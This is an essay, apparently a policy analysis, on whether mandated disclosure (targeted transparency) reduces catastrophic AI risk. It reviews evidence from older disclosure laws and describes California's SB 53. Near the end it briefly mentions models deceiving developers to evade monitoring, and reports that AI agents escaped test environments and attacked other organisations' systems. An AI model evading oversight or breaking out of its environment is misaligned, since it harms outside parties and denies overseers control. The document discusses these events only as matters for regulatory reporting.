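# When disclosure changes decisions: targeted transparency theory and frontier AI risk

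## How targeted transparency is meant to work

Targeted transparency is a form of regulation in which a law requires an organisation to publish standardised facts about a product or practice, so that readers will choose differently and the organisation will then change what it does. Food labels, company accounts and the hygiene grades in some restaurant windows are familiar examples. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish a good deal about catastrophic risk (the risk of mass casualties or very large damage), and some jurisdictions have begun to require it. When one of these companies publishes a two-hundred-page risk report, the theory of targeted transparency is largely a way of working out who should do what differently after reading it. If no reader has anything to do differently, the theory gives little reason to expect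 the report to reduce the risk.

AI developers publish several kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and what the company says it will do if those safeguards aren't ready. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its capabilities, the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong, such as the theft of a model or a model evading its operator's controls. Some companies also publish longer risk reports, which use test results to argue for an overall judgement of how dangerous their systems are. Developers wrote many of the early documents voluntarily, but the theory concerns disclosure that the law requires.

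### What counts as targeted transparency

The term "targeted transparency" comes from *Full Disclosure*, by the political scientist Archon Fung, the lawyer Mary Graham and the economist David Weil. At Harvard's Kennedy School, the three noticed that American legislators had begun to use disclosure as a regulatory tool, alongside standards and taxes. By their own account, they started as sceptics. Elena Fagotto worked with them on what makes disclosure laws effective.

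*Full Disclosure* (2007) defines targeted transparency as a government requirement to release "standardized, comparable, and disaggregated information" about specific products or practices to a broad audience for a public policy purpose. Each law specifies that purpose, the organisations that must disclose, the scope of the information, its format and channel, and a means of enforcement, but not a particular group of readers. Most of the laws give the audience only as "the public", and the American campaign finance law of 1971 named the electorate. *Full Disclosure* presents this as an advantage, since a law can then serve readers whom nobody foresaw. But leaving the audience this broad also lets legislators pass a disclosure law without asking whether anyone in particular can use the information.

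Freedom-of-information laws open government files so that citizens can hold officials to account, with openness as an end in itself, whereas targeted transparency is meant to influence particular choices. Warnings are also meant to influence particular choices, but they leave out the facts. The choking warning on an American toy box gives parents an instruction that experts have already settled on, but no figures on how often children choke. A targeted transparency law would give parents those figures and let them decide.

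*Full Disclosure* uses workplace safety to contrast targeted transparency with standards and taxes. Under a safety standard, an inspector can require a guard on a machine, and the manager knows whether he has complied. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes this as an unambiguous signal with a mandated response. A performance standard lets the manager choose his method, but he is still measured against a stated goal. A tax also sends a clear signal, but it leaves the response to the employer. Workers' compensation insurance works much like a tax on injuries, since an employer with more accidents pays a higher premium and can decide how much to spend on safety.

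Disclosure leaves open both what pressure a company will face and how it will respond. In 1983 American regulators required employers to inform workers about hazardous chemicals on site, while leaving the use of those chemicals to other rules. Any pressure to change had to come from the workers, who might ask for a safer solvent, demand higher pay, quit, or do nothing. The employer had to interpret their behaviour and could also choose to do nothing. Targeted transparency theory therefore describes disclosure as an ambiguous signal with a discretionary response. This makes disclosure a light-handed tool, but its outcome is hard to predict because the signal may arrive through sales, share prices, staff departures or political campaigns.

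### The action cycle

Fung and his co-authors break the route from law to outcome into six steps, which they call the action cycle. (They write "users" for the people here called readers.) Los Angeles County's restaurant grades show the cycle at its simplest:

1. **A rule compels disclosure.** Since 1998 the county has required restaurants to post a grade of A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection.
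2. **New information becomes public.** The grade, which condenses an inspector's 100-point checklist, goes up in the window.
3. **Readers perceive and weigh it.** A couple looking for dinner see a C and wonder about the kitchen.
4. **Readers act.** They eat next door.
5. **The discloser perceives and weighs their action.** The manager sees empty tables and suspects the grade.
6. **The discloser responds.** He cleans the kitchen and deals with the mice.

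Publication completes only the first two steps. For an AI risk report to work as intended, someone then has to find the relevant passage and change a decision because of it, for example by refusing to buy the model or opening an inquiry. The developer has to notice that decision, connect it with what it published, and change the model or its safeguards. Each of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

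Disclosers also sometimes act before disclosure begins. Fung and colleagues report that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first legally required figures came out, and that food companies launched healthier product lines well before nutrition labels became compulsory. They interpret these anticipatory responses as managers trying to predict how customers, employees or investors will react. Readers therefore still matter, since a manager who expected nobody to react would presumably have less reason to act early.

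The other short cut needs no outside reader, only a duty to produce facts that the company did not already have in front of it. *Full Disclosure* notes that disclosers may change their practices because of what they learn from producing these facts. Toxic pollution reporting forced companies to measure and add up their releases, often for the first time. Some chief executives who had to sign the reports said that signing made them pay attention to their company's total pollution as they never had before.

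### How information enters a decision

People have little time for most of their choices, so they fall back on rules of thumb and settle for an option that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. New information has to overcome these habits before it can change a decision. In targeted transparency theory, information is "embedded" when it does so and becomes part of how someone ordinarily decides. The theory has three conditions for this.

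Readers must see the information as useful for their own goals. They will see little value in it if they think they already know enough or if they have no real alternative. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, and many workers who learn of a hazardous chemical can neither change jobs easily nor persuade the manager to replace it.

The information must also be compatible with the reader's routine in format, time and place. The restaurant grade is, because anyone who went to school understands letter grades and the card hangs at the door, where people decide whether to go in. Official pollution data fit less well, since a family choosing a house is unlikely to look for a technical government report and the estate agent doesn't have it on the desk.

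The remaining condition is comprehensibility, which here means that readers can relate the information to the decision they face. The chemical safety sheets that American employers must post are a standard example of failure, since workers in one study understood only about 60 per cent of the contents. Plain wording is not enough. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 were simple, but *Full Disclosure* points out that the public couldn't tell what kind of attack the colours referred to, or where, and that the advice at one level was to "be alert to suspicious activity". A statement that an AI model has crossed some risk threshold could fail in the same way if readers can't connect it with anything they might do.

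Ratings can solve some of these problems, but they sacrifice some accuracy for simplicity and replace the reader's judgement of what matters with an official's. In targeted transparency theory, this trade-off is worthwhile where experts agree and readers want similar things. Where the science is disputed or changing quickly, a single score may confuse people, and more detailed data suit only sophisticated readers, who act as intermediaries and interpret the data for everyone else. AI risk looks much closer to this second situation. However, an intermediary such as an advocacy group may exaggerate a danger for its own purposes.

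All three conditions apply again to the discloser, who this time is reading the readers:

- **Value.** A response has to touch something the organisation cares about. A school with a poor report card will worry about falling enrolment, but probably not about whether its pupils find well-paid jobs years later.
- **Compatibility.** The organisation has to be able to receive the signal and act on it in time. Carmakers can't respond quickly when buyers avoid models that roll over, because a design cycle often takes three or four years.
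- **Comprehensibility.** The organisation has to read the signal correctly. A cereal company may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers have in fact started reading the sugar content.

*Full Disclosure* calls a law doubly embedded when readers use the disclosed information in their decisions and the discloser considers readers' reactions in its own. It describes highly effective laws as doubly embedded.

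### Effect and effectiveness

A disclosure can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. An example from research on targeted transparency is the nutrition label on a packet of biscuits, which Congress required to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. If shoppers keep choosing by price and taste, the label has no effect. If they switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, or pick healthier biscuits and then eat enough extra to cancel the benefit, the label has changed their behaviour but the policy has not worked. The label is effective only if the change in behaviour significantly advances the purpose of the law, here by making people's diets healthier.

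The stricter wording in *Full Disclosure* defines effectiveness by the discloser's response, the last step in the cycle. The importance of that step is easy to miss in the biscuit example, because a shopper can improve her own diet whether or not the manufacturer changes a recipe. People mostly can't protect themselves from catastrophic risk this way, since someone who stops using a company's AI model remains about as exposed as before to any disaster it might help cause. The stricter wording therefore seems right for AI disclosures, where a reader's reaction matters little unless it changes what the developer, or someone with power over the developer, does.

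Targeted transparency theory holds that embedding is necessary for effectiveness but not sufficient. One reason is that users and disclosers can have different goals from the law's. Many shoppers who learned to use nutrition labels wanted to lose weight, so they counted calories and ignored saturated fat, and food companies got mixed signals about what to sell. Disclosers' goals diverge further from the law's, since mandatory disclosure usually concerns facts they would rather keep quiet. Some companies reduced their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it. Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001, moved its losses off the balance sheet. In that case disclosure was, if anything, too well embedded, because investors had become obsessed with quarterly earnings and companies went to extremes to deliver them. The theory doesn't require a discloser to share the law's aims,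 as long as its actions serve them. For example, a restaurant owner who cares only about money will still clean the kitchen.

The other reason is that people misread the information. The pollution law reported releases in pounds, and journalists treated pounds as a measure of danger. Headlines about the "worst polluters" encouraged managers to cut the total weight of releases rather than the most harmful chemicals. Fung and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people tend to overestimate rare catastrophes and have particular trouble connecting low-probability risks with everyday decisions. Both findings apply to disclosures about catastrophic risk.

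### Which problems disclosure can solve

The 2004 paper ends by sorting policy problems into three classes. In the first, which includes restaurant hygiene, disclosure can be enough by itself. Readers are choosing badly because they lack certain facts, they are willing and able to choose better once they have those facts, and their new choices would push disclosers in the right direction.

A second class needs disclosure together with other rules. American banks must publish their mortgage lending by race, income and neighbourhood, and community groups used the figures to identify discrimination. Those groups might have lacked the power to make a bank respond, but regulators consider the same data when a bank asks permission to merge, so a bank planning a merger has a strong reason to listen. The paper also lists mortgage reporting among its examples of the first class, which suggests that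 the two classes are less distinct than the scheme implies.

For the rest, disclosure is the wrong tool. For example, American employers must give sixty days' notice before closing a large plant. By then they have long since made the decision, and workers and towns often need more time to prepare. But employers have commercial reasons to keep the plan secret for as long as they can. The authors doubt that any notice period would suit both sides, and rewording the notice would not help.

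*Full Disclosure* widened the study from eight laws to eighteen, three of them international. A count in its chapter *An Unlikely Policy Innovation* found 133 American federal rules of this type in ten years. Another chapter, *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, looked ahead to systems in which readers would help to produce the information themselves, though the authors had found no complete example. For judging a new disclosure, the most useful addition is in the final chapter, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, which replaces the three classes with six features of a suitable problem:

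- A gap in information contributes substantially to the risk, and somebody can close it.
- People agree on how to measure improvement.
- The risk is simple enough to communicate.
- Readers have the will, the capacity and the mental tools to choose better.
- Disclosers are able to reduce the risk.
- It is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others.

Leaded petrol illustrates the last of these. Congress banned it rather than requiring labels and letting drivers choose, because lead damages children's nervous systems and legislators would not accept that some communities should breathe more of it than others. Catastrophic AI risk raises the same difficulty more acutely, since one careless developer could harm people who had nothing to do with its products.

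In *Targeting Transparency*, published in *Science*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) restate the theory with more attention to government and to gaming. They tell policymakers to use another approach where no agreed metrics exist, where nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or where the responsible agency lacks the capacity to design and oversee the system. They also warn against partial disclosure. Hospitals that must publish some safety measures may let unreported risks grow, or discourage the sickest patients from coming in. An AI developer that had to publish results on a fixed set of tests would face a similar temptation. They concede that researchers still know little about how disclosure compares with the alternatives, even for obesity, where some governments have posted calorie counts and others have taxed or banned the product.

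## What older disclosure laws achieved

Anyone who judges an AI risk report by the action cycle assumes that the cycle describes how disclosure laws work. The original evidence for the cycle comes from eight American laws, which Fung and colleagues rated after reading the existing research on each. They called a law highly effective if most readers and disclosers had changed their behaviour significantly and in the direction policymakers wanted. A moderately effective law had changed the behaviour of a substantial share of them but left gaps or caused side effects. An ineffective law had changed behaviour very little, or in some other direction. They also recorded how embedded the information had become among readers and among disclosers.

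| What the law discloses | Rating | Embedded in readers' decisions? | Embedded in disclosers' decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High | Strongly | Strongly |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | High | Yes | Yes: owners improve cleanliness |
| Mortgage lending | High | Borrowers no; community groups and regulators yes | Yes: banks improve lending |
| Nutrition | Moderate | Varies | Strongly |
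| Toxic releases | Moderate | Home buyers no; regulators and some environmental groups yes | Yes: managers clean up |
| Workplace chemicals | Moderate | Unclear | Yes: employers switch to safer chemicals |
| Hospital safety | Ineffective | Weakly | Varies |
| Plant closings | Ineffective | No | No |

The table fits the theory fairly well, with the most embedded disclosures at the top and the least embedded at the bottom. But the sample is only eight laws, chosen because they were mature, had strong public backing and had attracted a lot of research. A law that legislators soon repealed or that nobody studied could not have been included. The research was also uneven, since some studies followed a disclosure through to an outcome while others checked only whether companies complied or whether readers understood.

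Fung and colleagues had to choose between conflicting studies even to rate company accounts. The economist George Stigler compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955, and concluded that the disclosure rules of 1934 made no important difference to their quality. George Benston found no measurable effect on share prices or on investors' risk. Later studies were more favourable to disclosure. One found that returns varied less once disclosure became compulsory, and another that companies newly covered by a 1964 law had unusually high returns. Fung and colleagues sided with the later studies.

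### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by the economists Jin and Leslie, provides the best-known evidence for targeted transparency. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera film of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Los Angeles County voted for hygiene grades a month later, and they took effect in January 1998. Restaurants had little warning, which made it easier to compare their behaviour before and after the grades.

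Jin and Leslie combined inspection results with confidential sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 per cent more revenue than it would have with a B. Average inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. But restaurants that had to display a C lost only about 1 per cent of their revenue, according to Fung and colleagues.

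The hospital figures mattered because the inspection scores were ambiguous. Scores could have risen because kitchens became cleaner, or because inspectors marked more generously once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. The fall in hospital admissions suggested that kitchens had become cleaner. After the paper with this result appeared, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that officials or commentators cited this finding in 61 per cent of the adoption debates they identified.

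Ho and colleagues at first accepted the finding. They were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle and wanted to use hospital admissions as the main outcome. But admissions for food-borne illness are so few and vary so much that even a 20 per cent fall would have been hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added official counts of reported illness, including salmonella cases back to 1964.

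The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state just before Los Angeles County began grading restaurants. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began. In neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, they fell by 41 per cent in 1998, compared with 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found roughly the same benefit.

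Jin and Leslie's model also had a fault. It compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, but it allowed the two kinds of illness to follow separate trends only in Los Angeles and assumed a single shared trend everywhere else. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, this model estimates that admissions for food-borne illness fell by roughly a quarter. With separate trends in both Los Angeles and the comparison area, the estimate is a rise of about 2 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

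Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion. They still found a pronounced fall in cases in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, though not relative to the rest of the south. They suggested this might be because the grades had improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant effect, and spillovers can't explain why cases began to fall several years before the grades existed. The outbreak seems the better explanation. The grades may still have affected health, because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledged in a working version, the sounder methods are too weak to detect even quite large effects.

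Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still decent evidence that diners used the grades and that restaurants' scores improved. There is less reason to think that the scores reflect cleaner kitchens, because the hospital data no longer rule out the possibility that inspectors marked generously. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil directed, reports illness reductions of 13 to 20 per cent on its website, but it also mentions evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time and Ho's earlier finding of grade inflation in San Diego. Although the grades had an effect in the theory's terms, nobody has convincingly shown that they were effective.

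Some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display their grade, and Jin and Leslie found only small differences between those cities and the ones that made display compulsory. This also complicates a theory about legal duties, because the standard format may have mattered more than the compulsion. But restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory, as it soon did in most places.

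### Toxic pollution reports

In 1986, two years after a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, the US Congress required manufacturers to report how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical they released. The resulting database, the Toxics Release Inventory, soon gained a reputation as one of the government's most effective pollution controls, although the law did not require anyone to pollute less.

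Investors reacted first. In research that Fung and colleagues summarise, James Hamilton found that the companies involved lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out, and $6.2 million if journalists had covered their releases. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen studied 40 companies with heavy press coverage and the sharpest share-price reactions, and found that 32 later cut their emissions relative to revenue. On average, the 40 companies cut 1.84 pounds per thousand dollars of revenue, against 0.17 pounds for other companies weighted to match their industries. They also cut more than the 40 largest polluters, which suggests that embarrassment mattered more than the amount of pollution. Another team, however, found no significant fall in share prices in the first year, but clear falls in the five years after it.

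Reported releases fell by more than half between 1988 and 1999. Most of the drop came early, with a fall of 37 per cent in the first five years and another 10 per cent in the next five. It is hard to say how much of this decline made anyone safer. Some companies had only changed their estimates. Others replaced a listed chemical with one that wasn't necessarily less toxic, and the total amount of toxic waste increased even as emissions fell.

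One study in Massachusetts found that these reports had no apparent effect on house prices, although home buyers were expected to be important readers. Another study found that prices within a mile of a polluting site rose after the figures came out, perhaps because residents had feared something worse. There is little sign that workers or shoppers made lasting use of the data, and most advocacy groups did not build campaigns around it.

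Officials used the reports. Federal regulators had pressed for stricter rules on toxic chemicals for more than a decade without reliable figures, so the reports were immediately useful to them and to sympathetic members of Congress. Companies could see that stricter laws were a real possibility. One study also found that emissions fell further in states that added their own rules on the same chemicals than in states with only the federal reporting requirement.

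*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, in the California Law Review, is harsher. It argues that environmental disclosure laws, including this one, have mostly failed to achieve their goals, and that persuasion and market pressure do little to change polluters' behaviour. It finds more promise in disclosures that work through legal mechanisms. The early share-price studies suggest that market pressure had some effect, at least on well-known companies in the first years. But over the longer run, the evidence is stronger for pressure from officials than for pressure from consumers or neighbours.

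### Readers with and without power

The mortgage law received the same rating as the restaurant grades even though borrowers did not use the lending figures to choose a bank. Community groups and regulators used them instead, at first to show that discrimination was common. Federal Reserve researchers found that lenders rejected minority applicants 7 to 8 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same financial characteristics.

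The community groups' leverage over banks came from merger reviews, in which a separate law, the Community Reinvestment Act, required regulators to consider banks' lending records. Banks tended to improve their lending before they applied to merge. A bank at the 75th percentile for lending to poorer borrowers was 0.8 percentage points more likely to acquire another bank the following year than one at the 25th. Some groups also used the reviews to extract favourable deals for themselves.

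Between 1993 and 2000, home loans to Black borrowers rose by 94 per cent and loans to Hispanic borrowers by 140 per cent. It is much less clear how much of this growth the disclosure law caused, because interest rates were low, the economy was growing and government-backed lending expanded. One study found that most of the growth in minority lending came from institutions not covered by the Community Reinvestment Act, so the threat to a merger can't have been their motive. The evidence therefore seems too weak to call the law "highly effective", although the research on mergers does support the mechanism.

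Nutrition labels raise a similar problem of timing. Fat fell from 41.1 per cent of Americans' calories in the late 1970s to 33.6 per cent in 1995, but labels only became compulsory in 1994, so they can explain very little of the decline. Supermarket sales of salad dressing provide more specific evidence. The fattiest dressings lost market share after labelling began, and they lost more in high-income areas.

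Workers, the main intended readers of chemical safety sheets, had few options and often had bad information. One evaluation of 150 sheets found that only 11 per cent were accurate in all four areas it checked, and fewer than half correctly described the health effects. Workers in several studies said they had changed their habits, but all the documented successes came from unionised workplaces, where a union could explain the sheets and press for changes. More than 90 per cent of private-sector workers had no union. Employers responded more clearly. In one official survey, 30 per cent had switched to a safer chemical, apparently in part because they feared being sued. The sheets were also useful to companies that bought chemicals from one another.

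Hospital report cards influenced few of the patients they were meant for. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. In a survey of Pennsylvania patients, 12 per cent had known about the ratings before their operation, and fewer than 1 per cent both knew their surgeon's or hospital's correct rating and said it had influenced their choice. Most had little choice anyway because of the urgency of the operation, the hospital's location and their insurance terms.

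Even so, death rates after heart surgery in New York fell between 1989 and 1992. The study that reported this also found that patients were getting sicker, which would make the improvement more impressive. Other researchers suspected that hospitals had improved their figures by choosing healthier patients. In one survey, most Pennsylvania surgeons admitted they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and a later analysis of both states found that operations had shifted towards healthier patients. Fung and colleagues rated the report cards ineffective. But if the New York improvement was real, some hospitals responded to publication even though hardly any patients read the report cards, which the simple version of the action cycle would not predict.

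Plant-closing notices failed at an earlier step. In 2001 American employers gave the required notice for about 36 per cent of the closures and mass layoffs that qualified. No agency enforced the law, so workers could only sue. Workers who received notice were more likely to go straight into another job, but those of them who didn't tended to stay unemployed for longer than workers who had received no notice. Because most of the time no one received the information, it is hard to treat this as a test of whether information became embedded.

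### The problem of circular evidence

Some entries in the ratings table describe outcomes. Fung and colleagues judged that hygiene grades had become embedded in restaurant owners' decisions because owners improved cleanliness, and that workplace chemical disclosure had become embedded in employers' decisions because employers switched to safer chemicals. The laws existed to produce these improvements, and Fung and colleagues counted them again when they rated effectiveness. The link between embedding and effectiveness therefore comes partly from measuring the same thing twice, at least for disclosers.

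The definitions of "effective" and "embedded" also overlap. A disclosure is effective when readers and disclosers change their decisions in a helpful way, and information is embedded when it enters those decisions. It would be very hard to find a law that was effective but not embedded, so the claim that embedding is necessary is partly true by definition. Fung and colleagues also developed the theory from the same eight laws they used to illustrate it. They describe their method as inductive, which is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but the same laws can't also provide an independent test of it.

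A related weakness is that an assessor can choose the reader after seeing the result. Home buyers ignored the toxic release figures and borrowers ignored the mortgage figures, but regulators took an interest in both, so both count as embedded in someone's decisions. An assessor trying to explain a successful disclosure can nearly always find someone who read it. Assessors can avoid this problem by naming the reader and the decision before looking at the outcome.

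Parts of the theory survive the objection. An observer can check in advance several of the conditions for embedding, such as whether a worker could realistically change jobs or whether a hygiene score is on display where people choose a restaurant. The theory also predicts that moving an already public fact to a place where people make decisions will change their behaviour. That prediction could turn out to be false, and a few researchers have come close to testing it.

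### Moving public facts to where people decide

The best of these tests comes from American mines. Government inspectors cite mines for safety violations, and the records were already public in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act, mainly a financial reform law, required some mine owners to include them in their financial reports as well. The requirement applied only to companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines that had other owners.

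Citations and injuries fell at the mines whose owners had to report, compared with other mines. Christensen and colleagues put each fall at about 11 per cent in an earlier version of their paper. Another draft covered 151 registered owners and, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, put the fall in injuries at 13 per cent. Labour productivity also fell. That is a drawback, but it makes the result more believable, since a company that had only tidied up its paperwork would have no obvious reason to produce less per worker.

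Investors seem to have been part of the reason. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company's value fell by about 0.39 per cent on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners are at immediate risk. Christensen and colleagues also examined mutual funds' holdings and concluded that greater awareness of safety was a likely explanation for the improvement. Investors could have looked up the same records before, but apparently many hadn't. But directors and lawyers see a financial report before investors do, so some of the pressure may have come from inside the company.

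A similar experiment took place on Yelp, a website where people find and review restaurants. San Francisco's hygiene scores were public, but diners rarely had them to hand when choosing where to eat. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with the city and Yelp to add the scores to restaurants' Yelp pages. The first stage covered about 4,000 restaurants, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Restaurant Hygiene and Social Media*. The conference version of *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that purchase intentions, inferred from users' activity on the site, fell by 12 per cent for low-scoring restaurants relative to the rest.

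Dai and Luca then added a prominent alert to the pages of the worst restaurants, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. This supports the earlier finding that diners respond to hygiene scores, without relying on the disputed hospital figures. However, it has the same weakness at the end of the cycle, because a better score on the next inspection still depends on the inspector.

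In a third case, the United Kingdom required companies listed on its main stock markets to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports from 2013. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger, Reichelstein and colleagues, 2021) compared British companies under this duty with other European companies. Both groups had plants in the European Union's carbon market, whose public register already listed each plant's emissions. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins, although they faced no new limit on emissions. As with the mines, companies seem to have changed their behaviour because they had to report a number in a different place.

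None of these researchers assigned the disclosures at random, and registered mine owners or British companies may have differed from the rest in ways that the comparisons missed. But the three studies avoid most of the circularity, because the researchers could observe where the information appeared separately from what happened next. They make the claim about embedding considerably more credible than the original ratings do. The improvements at the mines and the British companies were modest, around a tenth, and the researchers could detect them only because the events were frequent and countable. Inspectors issue many citations every year, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen even under a careless developer, so anyone assessing a disclosure about catastrophic risk will have to look at earlier steps in the cycle, such as whether a reader acted and whether the developer changed a safeguard.

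### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure rarely works. They discuss laws that give ordinary people information for an unfamiliar and complicated choice, such as a mortgage, a medical treatment or a contract. For such a law to succeed, legislators have to pick the right facts, companies have to present them properly, and readers have to notice, understand and use them. Each of these steps is difficult, so they are unlikely to all go well.

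Much of their argument is about why readers don't use the information disclosed to them. Many people don't want to work through a difficult decision and would rather ask someone they trust. Many can't follow the words or the numbers. A single form may contain more than anyone can absorb, and even a short form competes for attention with all the others a person meets in a week. Simplifying one disclosure doesn't reduce the number of others, and a shorter explanation doesn't make a complicated choice simpler.

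Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain that legislators keep passing these laws anyway because disclosure costs the government little and offends hardly anyone, which makes it an easy response to a scandal. When a disclosure fails, the usual remedy is more disclosure. The law can do harm by replacing a rule that might have worked, and any benefits go mainly to educated readers. They conclude that lawmakers should stop treating disclosure as a default.

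Fung and his co-authors accept much of this. They also describe a chain that can break at several points, and they reject the idea that more information is always better. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect the chain to break nearly always, while Fung and his co-authors, in *Full Disclosure*, expect it to hold where legislators choose suitable problems and design the law around readers' habits. The restaurant grades were important to this dispute. As Ho and colleagues note, even Ben-Shahar and Schneider at one point treated them as an effective "emblem of simplification", although they also doubted the size of the fall in illness. Now that the health result is in question, the optimists have lost what was their best example, but the mine study is a more reliable one.

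Richard Craswell, another law professor, replied that critics were judging different kinds of disclosure by a single test. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success or Failure* (2013), he distinguishes two purposes. A static disclosure helps people choose well among the products already on sale, as when a shopper with high blood pressure looks for a soup with less salt. A dynamic disclosure gives sellers a reason to improve their products, for example by putting less salt in the ordinary soup. One label can serve both purposes or only one of them.

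If a label exists to help each shopper choose, a survey showing that most shoppers ignore it is close to decisive evidence against it. The same survey is much weaker evidence against a label meant to change the recipe, because a manufacturer may respond to a fairly small group of attentive customers, and inattentive customers then get the better soup too. Judging a dynamic disclosure requires checking whether products and practices improved and whether the disclosure caused the improvement.

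Nearly all disclosures about catastrophic AI risk are dynamic in this sense, because readers can do little to protect themselves and the aim is to make the developer more careful. Dismissing a safety framework because the public doesn't read it would therefore be a mistake. Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence concerns ordinary people facing forms they never asked for, and it applies only weakly to regulators or insurers who read such documents as part of their work. Their account of legislators applies better, because a duty to publish is also the easiest AI law to agree on. Craswell's reply doesn't support a disclosure that has no readers at all. A soup manufacturer changes its recipe because some customers check the label, or because it expects them to.

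## Whom the frontier AI disclosure laws address

The first step in judging an AI developer's disclosure is to read the law that requires it. A disclosure law usually has a stated goal and specifies who receives each document. It may also give that recipient a decision to make, such as whether to fine the developer or take the product off the market. If it doesn't, an assessor has to look elsewhere for a decision the disclosure could affect.

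Three laws matter most at the end of 2026. California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent compliance audits.

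### What California requires

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and manages risks from models it uses internally. With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

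The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" to inform the government and the public, but the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures it requires, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025). Each company picks its own thresholds and tests, so a reader may be unable to compare two companies' frameworks. SB 53 therefore only partly qualifies as targeted transparency, which means disclosing standardised and comparable facts.

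Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't assign any particular official to check the full text.

Two other kinds of document go only to officials at the state's Office of Emergency Services. One is the report of a "critical safety incident", which a company must file within 15 days of discovering the incident. Most kinds of incident count only if harm has already happened, so a company may have nothing to report if a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

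After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 how to extend reporting to such events. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the existing bar for a reportable incident as high.

The other confidential document is a summary of any assessment the company has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. SB 53 requires the Office to review incident reports and allows it to pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it has no equivalent provisions for the internal-use summaries. The Office must protect the summaries and restrict access to staff who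 need to know, but it has no stated duty to use them. An earlier version of the bill made these assessments public, according to the Assembly committee. The amendment therefore ended public access and sent the summaries to an office that has no particular decision to base on them.

The main official decision that SB 53 ties to the published documents is whether the attorney general sues. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report, makes a materially false or misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. Smaller developers must also report incidents but don't face the penalty.

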